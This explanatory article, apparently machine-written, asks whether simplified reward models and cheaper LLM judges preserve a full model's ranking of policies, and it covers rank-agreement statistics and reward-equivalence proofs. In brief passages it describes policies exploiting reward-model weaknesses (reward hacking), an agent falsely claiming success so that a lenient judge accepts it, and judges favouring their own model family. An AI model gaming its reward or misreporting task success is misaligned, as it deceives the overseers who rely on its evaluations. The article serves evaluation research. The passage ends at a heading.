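# Whether simplified reward models preserve the ranking of policies given by the full model

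## What it means for a simplified reward model to keep the ranking

A reward model takes a prompt and an AI system's output and returns a score for how good the output is. Developers usually fit it to human preferences, then use it to train systems and to compare finished ones by their average score. The best reward models tend to be large and slow, so developers often replace them with a simpler model, such as a smaller network or a less expensive language model instructed to grade outputs. The simpler model will get some scores wrong, but this may not matter for choosing among systems as long as they still rank in the same order.

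Suppose a team has ten versions of an agent that operates a computer and wants to know which one completes its tasks most often. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the cost of grading such runs with a judge, a language model prompted to score or compare the outputs of other systems. Grading 1,019 runs once cost about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8, $45 with GPT-5.5, and under $3 with the cheaper judges. For $100, the team could have Opus grade about a hundred runs of each version, or have a cheap judge grade a thousand runs of each with $70 left over. The cheap judge's accuracy against human labels was only about three percentage points lower on the full set, but on the 284 hardest runs the best judge under $3 got 57.0% right and Opus got 69.7%. These figures measure accuracy on single runs, whereas the team needs to rank the ten versions by their averages over many runs.

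### Policies, scores and averages

A policy is a system's rule for choosing outputs. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible output y. Each of the team's ten versions is one policy. The reward model gives each prompt and output a score r(x, y). As Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers commonly build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model and adding a small final layer that produces a single number.

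A policy's value, J, is the average of r(x, y) over prompts x from a fixed distribution and the outputs y that the policy produces for them. Sorting policies by J gives the ranking. In practice, the team estimates J by drawing prompts, letting the policy answer, and averaging the scores. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses the same quantity for agents that take many steps, with the sum of rewards along the way in place of a single score.

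A preference model works on pairs: it takes a prompt and two outputs and gives the probability that the first is better. The usual bridge between the two kinds is the Bradley–Terry model, in which

P(y₁ better than y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scored response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Fitting a reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded human choices most probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) notes that comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the scores, because the formula uses only their differences. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adds that the level may even vary between prompts,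 since adding any amount s(x) that depends only on the prompt x leaves every preference unchanged. If all policies answer the same prompts, this shift preserves their ranking, because each policy's value rises by the same average of s(x). If they answer different prompts, the averages can differ and the ranking can change.

The Bradley-Terry formula was meant for players who meet many opponents. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that an output in a preference dataset typically appears in only one comparison, so the network has to predict scores from features of the text. They also argue that a reward model need not recover the true scores, because any increasing transformation of them leaves the best output the same.

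A simplified model that orders every pair of outputs correctly is good enough for picking among outputs, but it can still misorder policies. Suppose policy A always produces outputs worth 0.5, and policy B produces outputs worth 0 half the time and 0.9 the other half. A has the higher average score, 0.50 against 0.45. If the simplified model squares every score, the outputs stay in the same order, but A's average falls to 0.25 and B's to about 0.41, which puts B ahead.

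### Ways of making a reward model cheaper

The full model is the reward or preference model whose ranking of policies the team wants to reproduce. A simplified model is any replacement that uses less compute or is less detailed, and these replacements can differ greatly in kind.

The most transparent one drops terms from the reward. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that earns 1 point for each of three rooms it cleans. If the simplified reward counts only the attic, it puts a robot that cleans the attic above one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, which is backwards. Counting the attic and the bedroom produces no such reversal. Coarser scores behave in much the same way. With true rewards of 1, 1.5 and 2 for attic, bedroom and kitchen, rounding everything to 1 reverses no pair of policies. Raise the kitchen to 3 and it does, because the kitchen alone is now worth more than the other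 two rooms together (3 against 2.5) while the rounded reward has it at 1 against 2. The same operation is safe or unsafe depending on the numbers. (Skalse and colleagues reserve the word "simplification" for a stricter case, in which strict preferences may become ties but no pair reverses and no tie breaks.)

The usual way to simplify a learned reward model is to use fewer parameters. *Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning via Reward-Guided Dual-Phase Search* (2025) replaced a reward model of 32 billion parameters with one of 7 billion to guide a search through solutions to mathematics problems. The larger model was consistently better, but the smaller one still clearly beat a majority vote among answers. That result measures the accuracy of final answers, so it doesn't show how the two models would rank policies. Distillation also trains the small model on the large one's judgments. In *OSReward*,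 Sun and colleagues trained models of 9 and 35 billion parameters on nearly 100,000 judgments from stronger judges, keeping only runs on which those judges almost all agreed. The resulting models cost 30 to 60 times less to run than the frontier judges. The filter produced clean labels but left the small models with no ambiguous examples to learn from. A developer can also keep the network and lower its numerical precision, storing each weight in, say, 8 or 4 bits instead of 16.

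Replacing pairwise comparison with a single score saves work too, since ten outputs need ten scores but forty-five comparisons. However, single scores can't represent circular preferences, such as those of someone who likes apples better than bananas, bananas better than cherries, and cherries better than apples (*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, 2024). *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that a group can have circular preferences even when no member does. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce a set of preferences if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle. If each preference in the fruit example holds with probability 70%, each has log odds of 0.85 and the sum is 2.54, so no set of scores can fit them.

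Last, the team can give the same grading instructions to a cheaper judge. A low-precision copy starts as the full model, and a distilled one has at least learned from a stronger model's verdicts. A judge from another company may have no connection with the full model, so there is little reason to expect its errors to be small or evenly spread. A team can also combine models, as Xu and colleagues do when they let a fast preference model handle the pairs it is confident about and send only the uncertain ones to an expensive judge.

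### The gap and the error

Whatever the kind of simplification, one piece of arithmetic decides whether two policies keep their order. Write r for the full model's score and r′ for the simplified model's, and call r′ − r the error on an output. Averaging over the outputs of policy A gives J′(A) = J(A) + e(A), where e(A) is the mean error on what A produces. The same holds for B, and subtracting one from the other gives

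J′(A) − J′(B) = [J(A) − J(B)] + [e(A) − e(B)].

The gap under the simplified model is the gap under the full model plus the difference between the mean errors. Say the full model values A at 0.70 and B at 0.65, and the simplified model's mean errors are +0.01 and +0.08. The values become 0.71 and 0.73, and the order reverses. Had both errors been +0.08, the simplified model would have been less accurate overall and the order would have survived, at 0.78 and 0.73. An error that all the policies share cancels. A reversal requires the errors to differ by more than the full gap, in the opposite direction, so policies of nearly equal value are the first to change places. (The two models have to be on a common scale before the errors mean anything, but stretching all of one model's scores by a positive factor never changes its ranking.)

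The identity shows that an inaccurate judge can still rank agents correctly if its error rates are the same for each agent. Sun and colleagues found that judges of computer-use runs are lenient. Across all judges, wrongly accepted failures outnumbered wrongly rejected successes three to one. One of the weakest judges, Qwen3-VL-30B, accepted 99.8% of the successful runs and rejected only 46.3% of the failed ones. If those two rates apply equally to two agents that succeed on 50% and 40% of tasks, the judge gives them success rates of about 77% and 72%, which are far too high but in the right order. But if the worse agent tends to end its failed runs with a confident claim of success, the judge might reject only 30% of its failures. That agent's measured success rate would then be 82%, and it would rank first. This second scenario is hypothetical but plausible, because the judges' verdicts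 depended much more on the agent's own account of its actions than on the screenshots.

In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to judges that compare pairs, using the Bradley–Terry formula. Each system has an ability, and each judge has an affinity for each system. The log odds of a win include the difference in ability plus the difference in affinity, so a judge's affinities cancel if they are equal. In GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, they estimated an affinity of 0.411 for systems from GPT-4's own family, enough to turn an even match into a 60% win rate. Collecting more comparisons makes the estimates more precise but doesn't remove this bias. Their framework also includes a term for how strict a judge is, which cancels only when every system faces the same judges.

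Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured such differences directly by having five judges decide 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous systems. For four of the judges, the table shows the mean difference between the judge's score and the human score for each company's systems, counting a win as 1 and a tie as one half. The last column, which follows from the paper's rank correlations, shows how many pairs of the nine systems the judge ranked in the opposite order from the voters.

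| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba | Misordered pairs (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.110 | +0.155 | +0.125 | −0.105 | −0.062 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.104 | +0.126 | +0.099 | −0.066 | −0.032 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.101 | +0.081 | −0.019 | −0.159 | −0.190 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +0.245 | −0.114 | −0.074 | −0.125 | −0.145 | 15 |

Flash-Lite's and Opus's errors have the same average size, 0.11 across the five companies, but Opus misordered three times as many pairs. Much of this difference comes from the direction of the errors. The voters ranked systems from Google and OpenAI in the top four places and Anthropic's three systems at the bottom. Flash-Lite's errors raise the top systems and lower the bottom ones, which widens the existing gaps. Opus's errors raise Anthropic's systems and lower those of Mistral and Alibaba just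 above them, moving Claude Opus 4 from seventh place to fourth. We would also expect a judge that sides with the majority more consistently than a single voter does to widen the gaps, so some of Flash-Lite's "error" may be noise in the votes.

### Agreement with what, and on which policies

Han and Kim compare each judge's ranking with human votes. A team that wants to replace Opus with Haiku needs to know whether Haiku reproduces Opus's ranking, which is a separate question. Haiku orders 2 pairs differently from the voters and Opus orders 6 differently, so the two judges disagree with each other on between 4 and 8 pairs. Haiku therefore looks like a mediocre substitute for Opus, even though it matches the votes better. Han and Kim suggest, but did not test, that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do. If so, Haiku's agreement with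 the votes should not reassure a team that chose Opus for its rigour.

The team can measure a simplified model's fidelity, meaning its agreement with the full model, without human labels. A simplified model that agrees perfectly will also reproduce every error in the full model's ranking. Measuring agreement with human preferences requires human labels and does not measure fidelity. The choice of full model also matters. *CyclicJudge* (2026) compared five judges on MT-Bench, and three different systems came first depending on the judge.

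The team may also use the simplified model to improve its policies. The simplest method is best-of-n, which draws n outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The result depends on which output ranks first, and small changes to the scoring can alter that. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), switching the judge's rubric from a fixed order to a balanced one changed the top output on 15% to 41% of prompts. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself by repeatedly sampling outputs and adjusting the system's parameters to make high-scoring ones more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy because, as Liu and colleagues explain, the system may otherwise drift towards outputs that exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

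Both methods change the mean error e, even though the error on each output stays the same. Suppose a policy produces two outputs equally often, each worth 0.60 under the full model, and the simplified model scores them 0.70 and 0.50. The errors average to zero, so the simplified model correctly ranks this policy below a rival that both models score at 0.65. If the system instead generates both outputs and keeps the one with the higher simplified score, it always keeps the output with the positive error. The policy's full value is still 0.60, but its simplified value rises to 0.70, so the simplified model now ranks it above the rival.

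A simplified model that ranks ten existing policies correctly may fail on the policies it helps to create. How badly it fails depends on which outputs it scores wrongly. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved, for a simplified mathematical setting of reinforcement learning, that wrong scores on outputs the starting policy almost never produces have a negligible effect over a limited stretch of training. Some errors even help, such as scoring a mediocre output too low when it would otherwise hold the policy back from better ones.

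## Measuring agreement between two rankings of policies

A team that has run both models on the same policies can compare the two rankings directly. Several statistics reduce that comparison to a single number, and the choice of statistic can change which of two simplified models appears to be the better substitute.

Suppose the full model assigns five policies, A to E, the values 0.80, 0.74, 0.73, 0.60 and 0.40. Three simplified models assign the same values, except that each swaps the values of two neighbouring policies. The table gives each simplified model's score on six measures of agreement.

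| Exchanged policies | Kendall's tau | Spearman's rho | Pearson's r | Weighted tau | Top-choice regret | Mean maximum rank violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.004 |
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.965 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.024 |
| D and E | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.608 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.080 |

Each model misorders one pair out of ten, so tau and rho are the same for all three. The other measures distinguish the models, but which one is worst depends on the measure. If a team will release the top policy, only swapping A and B matters. A team that wants to drop its weakest policy would care most about swapping D and E, which would lead it to discard a policy worth 0.60 and keep one worth 0.40.

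### Counting pairs

Kendall's tau compares the policies two at a time. Among n policies there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If the two models order P of them alike and Q of them oppositely, then

τ = (P − Q) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and 0 on average for unrelated ones. If there are no ties, the share of misordered pairs is (1 − τ)/2, which is 10% at a tau of 0.8. Tau is therefore easy to interpret, but it gives a pair of policies 0.01 apart the same weight as a pair 0.20 apart.

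Coarse scores often produce ties, and the usual remedy is tau-b, which Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, write as

τ_b = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + T)(P + Q + U)).

Here T counts the pairs that tie only under the simplified model, and U the pairs that tie only under the full one. Suppose a simplified model gives A, B and C a value of 1 and D and E a value of 0. It orders six pairs correctly, ties four and reverses none, so it is a formal simplification, and its tau-b is 6/√(10 × 6) = 0.77. The models in the table score higher, at 0.8, even though each puts a worse policy above a better one. A team might still prefer the ties, since a tie is at least a sign to look more closely.

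The same thing happens in published results. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the success rates of six robot policies by generating video of each attempt and asking GPT-5 whether it succeeded. The reference was 90 real attempts per policy rather than a fuller model. The paper reports a tau-b of 0.929, although no pair of policies was reversed. With six policies, that value is possible only if 13 of the 15 pairs agree, one pair is tied only in the predictions and one is tied only in reality, because 13/√(14 × 14) = 0.929. Reporting the numbers of reversed and tied pairs separately is more informative.

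### Rank positions and values

Spearman's rho compares positions. If d is the difference between a policy's ranks under the two models, and there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Rho squares the differences in rank, so one policy that falls a long way lowers it more than several small shifts do. Suppose the full model ranks five policies A, B, C, D, E, while one simplified model ranks them B, C, D, E, A and another ranks them C, B, A, E, D. Both simplified models misorder four pairs and have a tau of 0.2, but rho is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The second is still slightly worse at identifying the best policy, since it selects C and the first selects B. Rho also tends to be larger than tau for the same level of agreement, so a rho from one paper and a tau from another are not comparable.

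Pearson's correlation uses the values themselves. Writing m and m′ for the mean values under the two models,

r = Σ(J − m)(J′ − m′) / √(Σ(J − m)² · Σ(J′ − m′)²).

Pearson's r measures how close the points lie to a straight line, but a simplified model can preserve the ranking without a linear relationship. If it gave the five policies 0.95, 0.20, 0.19, 0.18 and 0.17, r would be only 0.54 even though the order would be perfect. Exchanging B and C changes the order but barely lowers r from 1, because their values are almost equal.

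### Giving some mistakes more weight

Weighted tau multiplies each pair by a weight w before counting:

τ_w = Σ w·s / Σ w,

where s is +1 for a pair that the models order alike and −1 for a pair that they order oppositely. Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, recommends adding the reciprocals of the two ranks, so that the top pair has weight 1 + 1/2 and the fourth and fifth policies have 1/4 + 1/5. (The weighted tau in the table uses these weights.) His motivation was a mismatch he noticed when ranking the articles of the English Wikipedia. Counting incoming links and computing PageRank gave nearly the same top 20, yet tau between the two full rankings was only 0.75, because of noise among the huge number of obscure articles. Weighted tau was 0.95. Tau also erred the other way, giving 0.92 for two measures of centrality whose top 20s had nothing in common,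 and there the weighted version fell to 0.28.

The value of a weighted tau depends a good deal on the choice of weights. In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) wanted to identify the best systems, so they multiplied the two weights instead of adding them and used one over the squared rank. In the five-policy example, their version gives 0.99 when D and E swap places and 0.06 when A and B do. Anyone who uses a weighted tau should therefore fix the weights before seeing the results.

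Top-choice regret is the full value that the team loses by taking the simplified model's favourite:

regret = (highest J) − (J of the policy with the highest J′).

Regret is in the same units as the reward, which makes it the natural measure for a single decision, but it depends only on which policy the simplified model ranks first. A simplified model that ranked the policies A, E, D, C, B would have zero regret and a tau of −0.2. If the team expects to reuse the model on other candidates, it can instead treat each pair of policies as a separate choice and average the regret over all pairs. The average regret is then 0.001 for a model that swaps B and C, 0.006 for one that swaps A and B, and 0.020 for one that swaps D and E.

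Mean maximum rank violation also depends on the size of the gaps. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, introduced it to compare success rates in a simulator with success rates on real robots. For each policy, find all the others that the cheap evaluation misorders with it, and take the largest reference gap among them, or zero if there are none. Then average over policies:

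MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |J(i) − J(j)| · [i and j misordered].

Exchanging D and E gives each a violation of 0.20, so the mean over the five policies is 0.40/5 = 0.08. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) adopts this measure because rho treats all ranking mistakes as purely ordinal, and *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) uses it on eight variants of one robot policy. However, the measure counts only each policy's worst violation, so it can miss other mistakes, and it gives a mistake at the top no more weight than one at the bottom. It also cannot exceed the gap between the best and worst policies, so if all five candidates lie within 0.02 of one another, even a completely reversed ranking scores below 0.02, which looks like excellent agreement.

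Two versions of the formula treat ties differently. The one that Li and colleagues print tests whether i is below j, so a tie in the simplified model's evaluation counts against the worse policy only, whereas Tu and colleagues test whether i is above j, so the tie counts against the better one. For the coarse model that gives A, B and C the same value, the first version yields 0.066 and the second 0.056.

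### Why close policies lower the agreement

All of these statistics describe a simplified model together with a particular set of policies. Suppose the simplified value of each policy is its full value plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions across policies. If σ is the standard deviation of the full values and ε that of the errors, then

r = σ / √(σ² + ε²).

For normal data, *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2010) gives the expected tau as (2/π) arcsin(r), so the expected share of misordered pairs is 1/2 − arcsin(r)/π.

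If σ is 0.15 and ε is about 0.073, then r is 0.9, the expected tau is 0.71, and the simplified model misorders about 14% of pairs. If the team then discards the weak candidates and σ falls to 0.05, ε stays the same, but r drops to about 0.57, tau drops to 0.38, and the share of misordered pairs rises to about 31%. The team would therefore have learned very little about how the model performs on the strong candidates by validating it on all of them.

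The average gap in a misordered pair falls from 0.059 in the wide set to 0.040 in the narrow one. But there are so many more misordered pairs that the average loss from choosing between two random policies rises from 0.008 to 0.012. Tossing a coin would lose 0.085 in the wide set and 0.028 in the narrow one. If the policies move closer still, the loss eventually shrinks again because the choice between them hardly matters.

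Li and colleagues add that r can vary widely when the reference values are close together, because small differences between them may be just noise. A report of tau or r should therefore state how far apart the policies' reference values were. Ideally, the trial policies would be about as close in value as the ones the team needs to compare.

### Outliers and close systems in practice

Research on automatic text metrics shows how large these effects can be. These metrics score translations or summaries with little effort, and the studies compare the scores with human ratings. The studies therefore measure agreement with people rather than with a full model, but the same distortions can affect the statistics.

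Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, reanalysed the systems submitted to a 2019 machine translation competition. BLEU, a metric that counts word sequences shared with a human translation, had a correlation of 0.97 with human ratings across 22 English–German systems. Two of those systems were outliers, which are easy to rank, and without them the correlation was 0.81. For YiSi-2, which compares a translation with the source text, removing the same two systems lowered the correlation from 0.92 to −0.01.

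An outlier can also hide agreement. On English–Russian, YiSi-2 gave one poor system a very high score, and removing that system changed the metric's correlation with human scores from −0.77 to 0.13. Dropping outliers automatically would be a mistake when comparing reward models, because a team needs to know if its simplified model badly overrates one policy. Mathur and colleagues identify outliers from the human scores alone, so that a metric's errors can't get a system excluded, and they caution against reporting only the correlation without outliers.

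Tau limits the influence of a single policy, but that influence is still large when there are few policies. In the five-policy example, E is far below the rest and appears in four of the ten pairs. A simplified model that ranked E last and ordered the other four at random would have an expected tau of 0.4.

Close systems have the opposite effect. Deutsch and colleagues found that recent summarisation papers typically claimed an improvement of about 0.5 points on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap between a summary and a human-written one. Among pairs of systems less than 0.5 points apart, the metric's ranking had almost no correlation with the human ranking. Its reasonably high overall correlation came from pairs much further apart than those researchers typically use it to compare.

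Mathur and colleagues tested whether automatic metrics fail on strong systems in particular by computing the metrics' correlations with human scores over sliding groups of four systems, from the worst to the best. On German–English, BLEU agreed perfectly with the human scores for the systems ranked second to fifth, but its correlation was −1 for the top four, even though the two groups share three systems. They found no consistent relation between the correlations and the quality of the systems, and concluded that four close systems are too few to show anything.

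Pooling results across tasks gives more data points when there are few policies to compare, but it can hide ranking errors. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares robot performance in simulation and reality, covers four methods per task. It treats rank statistics on four methods as unstable, so it computes one correlation over all 16 combinations of method and task. This correlation reflects the spread between tasks as well as the spread between methods. For example, four tasks might have average success rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, with the four methods spaced 2 points apart on each task. A simulator that got the task averages right but reversed the order of the methods on every task would then have a pooled correlation of 0.98. *H2RBench* also reports the mean maximum rank violation, computed within tasks, which would reveal such a reversal.

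### Agreement on outputs and agreement on policies

Developers often test reward models on single outputs, for instance by the share of output pairs that a model orders correctly. Comparing rankings of policies requires a different calculation. In *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) calculate the system-level correlation between two metrics by averaging each system's scores over all inputs and then correlating the two sets of averages. For the summary-level correlation, they correlate the systems' scores on each input separately and then average the correlations.

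Measured agreement can differ widely between single outputs and whole systems. In machine translation, *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) reports that metrics generally correlate much less with human scores on single segments of text than on whole systems. The metrics also agreed with human scores better on Chinese–English than on English–German for segments, but worse for systems.

A simplified reward model can order individual outputs poorly and still rank policies well, because averaging over many outputs reduces its noise. Suppose the full model's scores for a policy's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the simplified model adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The simplified model misorders about 31% of output pairs. But when each policy's score is averaged over 1,000 outputs, the standard deviation of the noise falls to about 0.01. If two policies differ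 by 0.05 under the full model, noise has about a one in ten thousand chance of reversing their order.

A small error can reverse the ranking of two policies if it favours one of them. Suppose policy A is better than policy B by 0.02, and the simplified model scores A's outputs correctly but adds 0.03 to the score of each of B's, perhaps because of their formatting. With the same spread of output scores, the model correctly orders all pairs of outputs from the same policy and misorders only about 4% of pairs with one output from each. It still ranks B above A, and collecting more outputs doesn't correct this.

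In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) compare a simplified reward model with a fuller one. They trained a compact network to reproduce, from camera images, the rewards that a simulator computes from exact object positions. Its accuracy on pairs of observations was above 80% when the normalised rewards differed by 0.06 to 0.7, but fell for larger differences. They attribute the drop to states that look alike but have very different rewards, such as the moments before and after an object slips from the gripper. Such errors could change the ranking of policies if some drop objects much more often than others, and accuracy over a general mix of observations would not reveal this.

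### How uncertain tau is with few policies

Two rankings of a small set of policies can agree by chance. Four policies have 24 possible orders, so a random ranking matches the full model's exactly about 4% of the time. With five policies, a random ranking has a tau of at least 0.8 in 5 cases out of 120, also about 4%.

When the agreement is real, the estimate still varies with the policies that happen to be in the trial. For normal data, Xu and colleagues give the variance of tau in their 2010 paper as

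Var(τ) = 2/(n(n − 1)) · [1 − t² + 2(n − 2)(1/9 − (4/π²) arcsin²(r/2))],

where t is the expected tau. At r = 0.9, where t is 0.71, the standard deviation is 0.25 for five policies, 0.14 for ten and 0.05 for fifty. With five policies, then, a tau of 0.4 and a tau of 1 are both unremarkable results for the same simplified model.

The choice of prompts adds further uncertainty, because each policy's value is estimated from a sample of them. Deutsch and colleagues ranked the same summarisation systems twice with the same metric, using different random samples of about 100 documents, and the two rankings typically agreed with a tau of only 0.6 to 0.8. Human ratings have this problem too. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) notes that a high correlation may reflect a lucky set of labels that a repeat of the experiment would not reproduce.

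Bootstrapping estimates both kinds of uncertainty by recomputing tau on random resamples of the data. The procedure that Deutsch and colleagues set out in 2021 works as follows, with policies in place of summarisation systems:

1. Arrange each model's scores in a table with a row for every policy and a column for every prompt. Both models must score the same outputs.
2. Draw as many policies as there are rows and as many prompts as there are columns, both with replacement, and take the same rows and columns from each table.
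3. Average each row and compute tau-b between the two sets of averages. A policy that appears twice ties with itself under both models, and tau-b leaves such pairs out.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results give a 95% interval.

Resampling only the prompts estimates how tau would vary for these particular policies. That is enough for a team with a fixed list of candidates, but not for one that plans to use the simplified model on future policies. Deutsch and colleagues computed 95% intervals for Pearson's r on half of the systems and inputs in three datasets, then checked how often the correlation on the other half fell inside, which should happen 95% of the time. It did so 82%, 98% and 94% of the time when they resampled both systems and inputs, compared with 58%, 70% and 68% when they resampled only the inputs.

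The bootstrap cannot make up for having too few policies. For any simplified model in the opening table, resampling the five policies gives a 95% interval for tau that runs from 0 to 1, and 58% of the resamples show perfect agreement. If the observed rankings agree perfectly, every resample gives a tau of 1, so the interval shrinks to a single point even though tau is still uncertain.

Even larger trials can leave wide intervals. With 16 systems and 100 human-rated summaries for each, Deutsch and colleagues (2022) report a 95% interval of −0.09 to 0.84 for the tau of ROUGE-2, a version of ROUGE based on word pairs. Running the automatic metrics on all 11,490 test documents, while keeping the same human ratings, narrowed the intervals by 51% on average on this dataset but only 16% on a second, and the human rankings remained unstable on both. A team can do the same with a simplified reward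 model that takes little compute to run on every prompt.

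## Proofs about when the order is kept exactly

A simplified model can put every pair of outputs in the right order and still misorder policies, because a policy's value is the average of its outputs' scores. For example, if policy A's outputs are always worth 0.5 and policy B's are worth 0.9 or 0 with equal probability, A has the higher average, 0.5 to 0.45. Squaring every score keeps the outputs in the same order but gives B the higher average, 0.405 to 0.25.

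Suppose B produces its better output with probability p. The full model scores A and B equally when p is about 0.56, and the squared model does so when p is about 0.31, so the two models rank A and B in opposite orders for every p in between, not just at even odds. A simplified model ranks all mixtures of outputs to a prompt the same way as the full model only if its score is a positive multiple of the full score plus a constant.

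Real policies answer many prompts, and some take many steps, so other changes to the reward also preserve the ranking. Several papers work out exactly which changes do. Their proofs compare two known reward functions, without human votes or sampling error, so the results apply directly to a full model and its replacement.

### Changes that leave every ranking intact

A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical description of an agent that takes many steps. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. It also has a distribution of starting states, a reward R(s, a, s′) for moving from s to s′ by action a, and a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less. A policy assigns probabilities to the actions in each state, and its value J is the expected sum of γᵗ times the reward at step t.

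In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) assume finitely many states and actions, with every state reachable. They prove that two rewards order all policies the same way if and only if some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution turns one reward into the other.

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Potential shaping starts from an arbitrary number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and replaces each reward by

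R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The added terms cancel along any run, except for −Φ at the starting state. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so every policy's value shifts by the same amount. Suppose γ is 0.9, and a developer gives a potential of 5 to the halfway page of an online form and 0 to everything else. The agent gains 4.5 on reaching that page and loses 5 when it leaves one step later. Discounting the loss by one step reduces it to 4.5, so the agent gains nothing overall.

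Rewarding the milestone without the matching deduction can greatly change the ranking. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that earns a large reward M at its terminal goal but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the simplified reward also gives a small reward at an instrumental goal, which is useful only for reaching the terminal goal, the agent can average M/20 per step by staying there. Going on to the terminal goal gives a lower average, so the simplified reward ranks a policy that never reaches the terminal goal above one that does.

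S′-redistribution, named after the symbol for the next state, moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the expected reward. Suppose an agent decides whether to send a request, which gets a reply half the time. A reward of 1 for sending it and a reward of 2 for each reply have the same expected value. But if the reply rate falls to 30%, the second reward averages 0.6 per request while the first is still 1. Two rewards that rank all policies alike in a test environment may therefore rank them differently in an environment where the results of actions have different probabilities. By contrast, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards that order all policies alike for one distribution of starting states do so for every distribution.

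The proof rests on visit counts. A policy's visit count for a state and action, d(s, a), is the expected number of times it takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted by γ. If R(s, a) is the reward averaged over next states, then

J = Σ d(s, a) · R(s, a),

so the value is linear in the visit counts. Two linear functions that order all policies alike must have the same ties and increase in the same direction, which means that J′ = aJ + b for some positive a. Scaling the reward produces the factor a, and giving every starting state a potential of −b produces the constant. Skalse and Abate then show, by counting dimensions, that redistribution and shaping with an average starting potential of zero are the only changes that leave all values exactly as they were.

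The raw distance between two rewards is a poor guide to whether they rank policies the same way. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) note in *STARC* that multiplying a reward by a large positive constant moves it far from the original without changing the ranking, and that a tiny reward is close to its negative even though the two rank policies in opposite orders.

Much weaker conditions are enough if the two rewards only have to share their optimal policies. Skalse and Abate then allow any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state. For example, squaring positive scores is allowed when a policy gives one answer per prompt, because the best answer stays the best. A proof that two rewards have the same optimal policy therefore doesn't show that they rank imperfect policies in the same order.

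### What remains when each prompt gets one answer

When a reward model scores a complete answer, the process has a single step. The state is the prompt x, the action is the output y, and the next state is always the end. Redistribution has nothing to move between, and shaping reduces to an offset for each prompt. Two models then order all policies alike exactly when

r′(x, y) = c · r(x, y) + s(x), with c > 0.

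The scale c must be the same for every prompt, though the offset s(x) can vary. Let q(x) be the frequency of prompt x. Moving a small probability δ from output y₂ to output y₁ on prompt x changes the policy's value by q(x) · δ · [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]. Some changes improve a policy on one prompt and worsen it on another. The two models rank the policies before and after every such change in the same order only if the ratio between the score differences on the two prompts is the same in both models, which requires the same c on both prompts.

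Suppose half the prompts are for mathematics and half are for essays. Policy A scores 0.9 on mathematics and 0.4 on essays, and policy B scores 0.7 on both, so B has the higher average, 0.70 to 0.65. A simplified model that doubles only the mathematics scores puts A ahead, 1.10 to 1.05. It still ranks any two answers to the same prompt correctly, so the standard accuracy test for reward models would not detect the error. Standardising the scores separately on each prompt has a similar effect, because it stretches the differences most on prompts where the answers are close in quality.

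No distilled or smaller network will satisfy the formula exactly, but the formula still helps separate harmless error from the rest. A team can score a sample of outputs with both models, fit one value of c and an offset for each prompt, and examine the remaining error, which is the only part that can reorder policies that answer the same prompts.

### Reversals and ties

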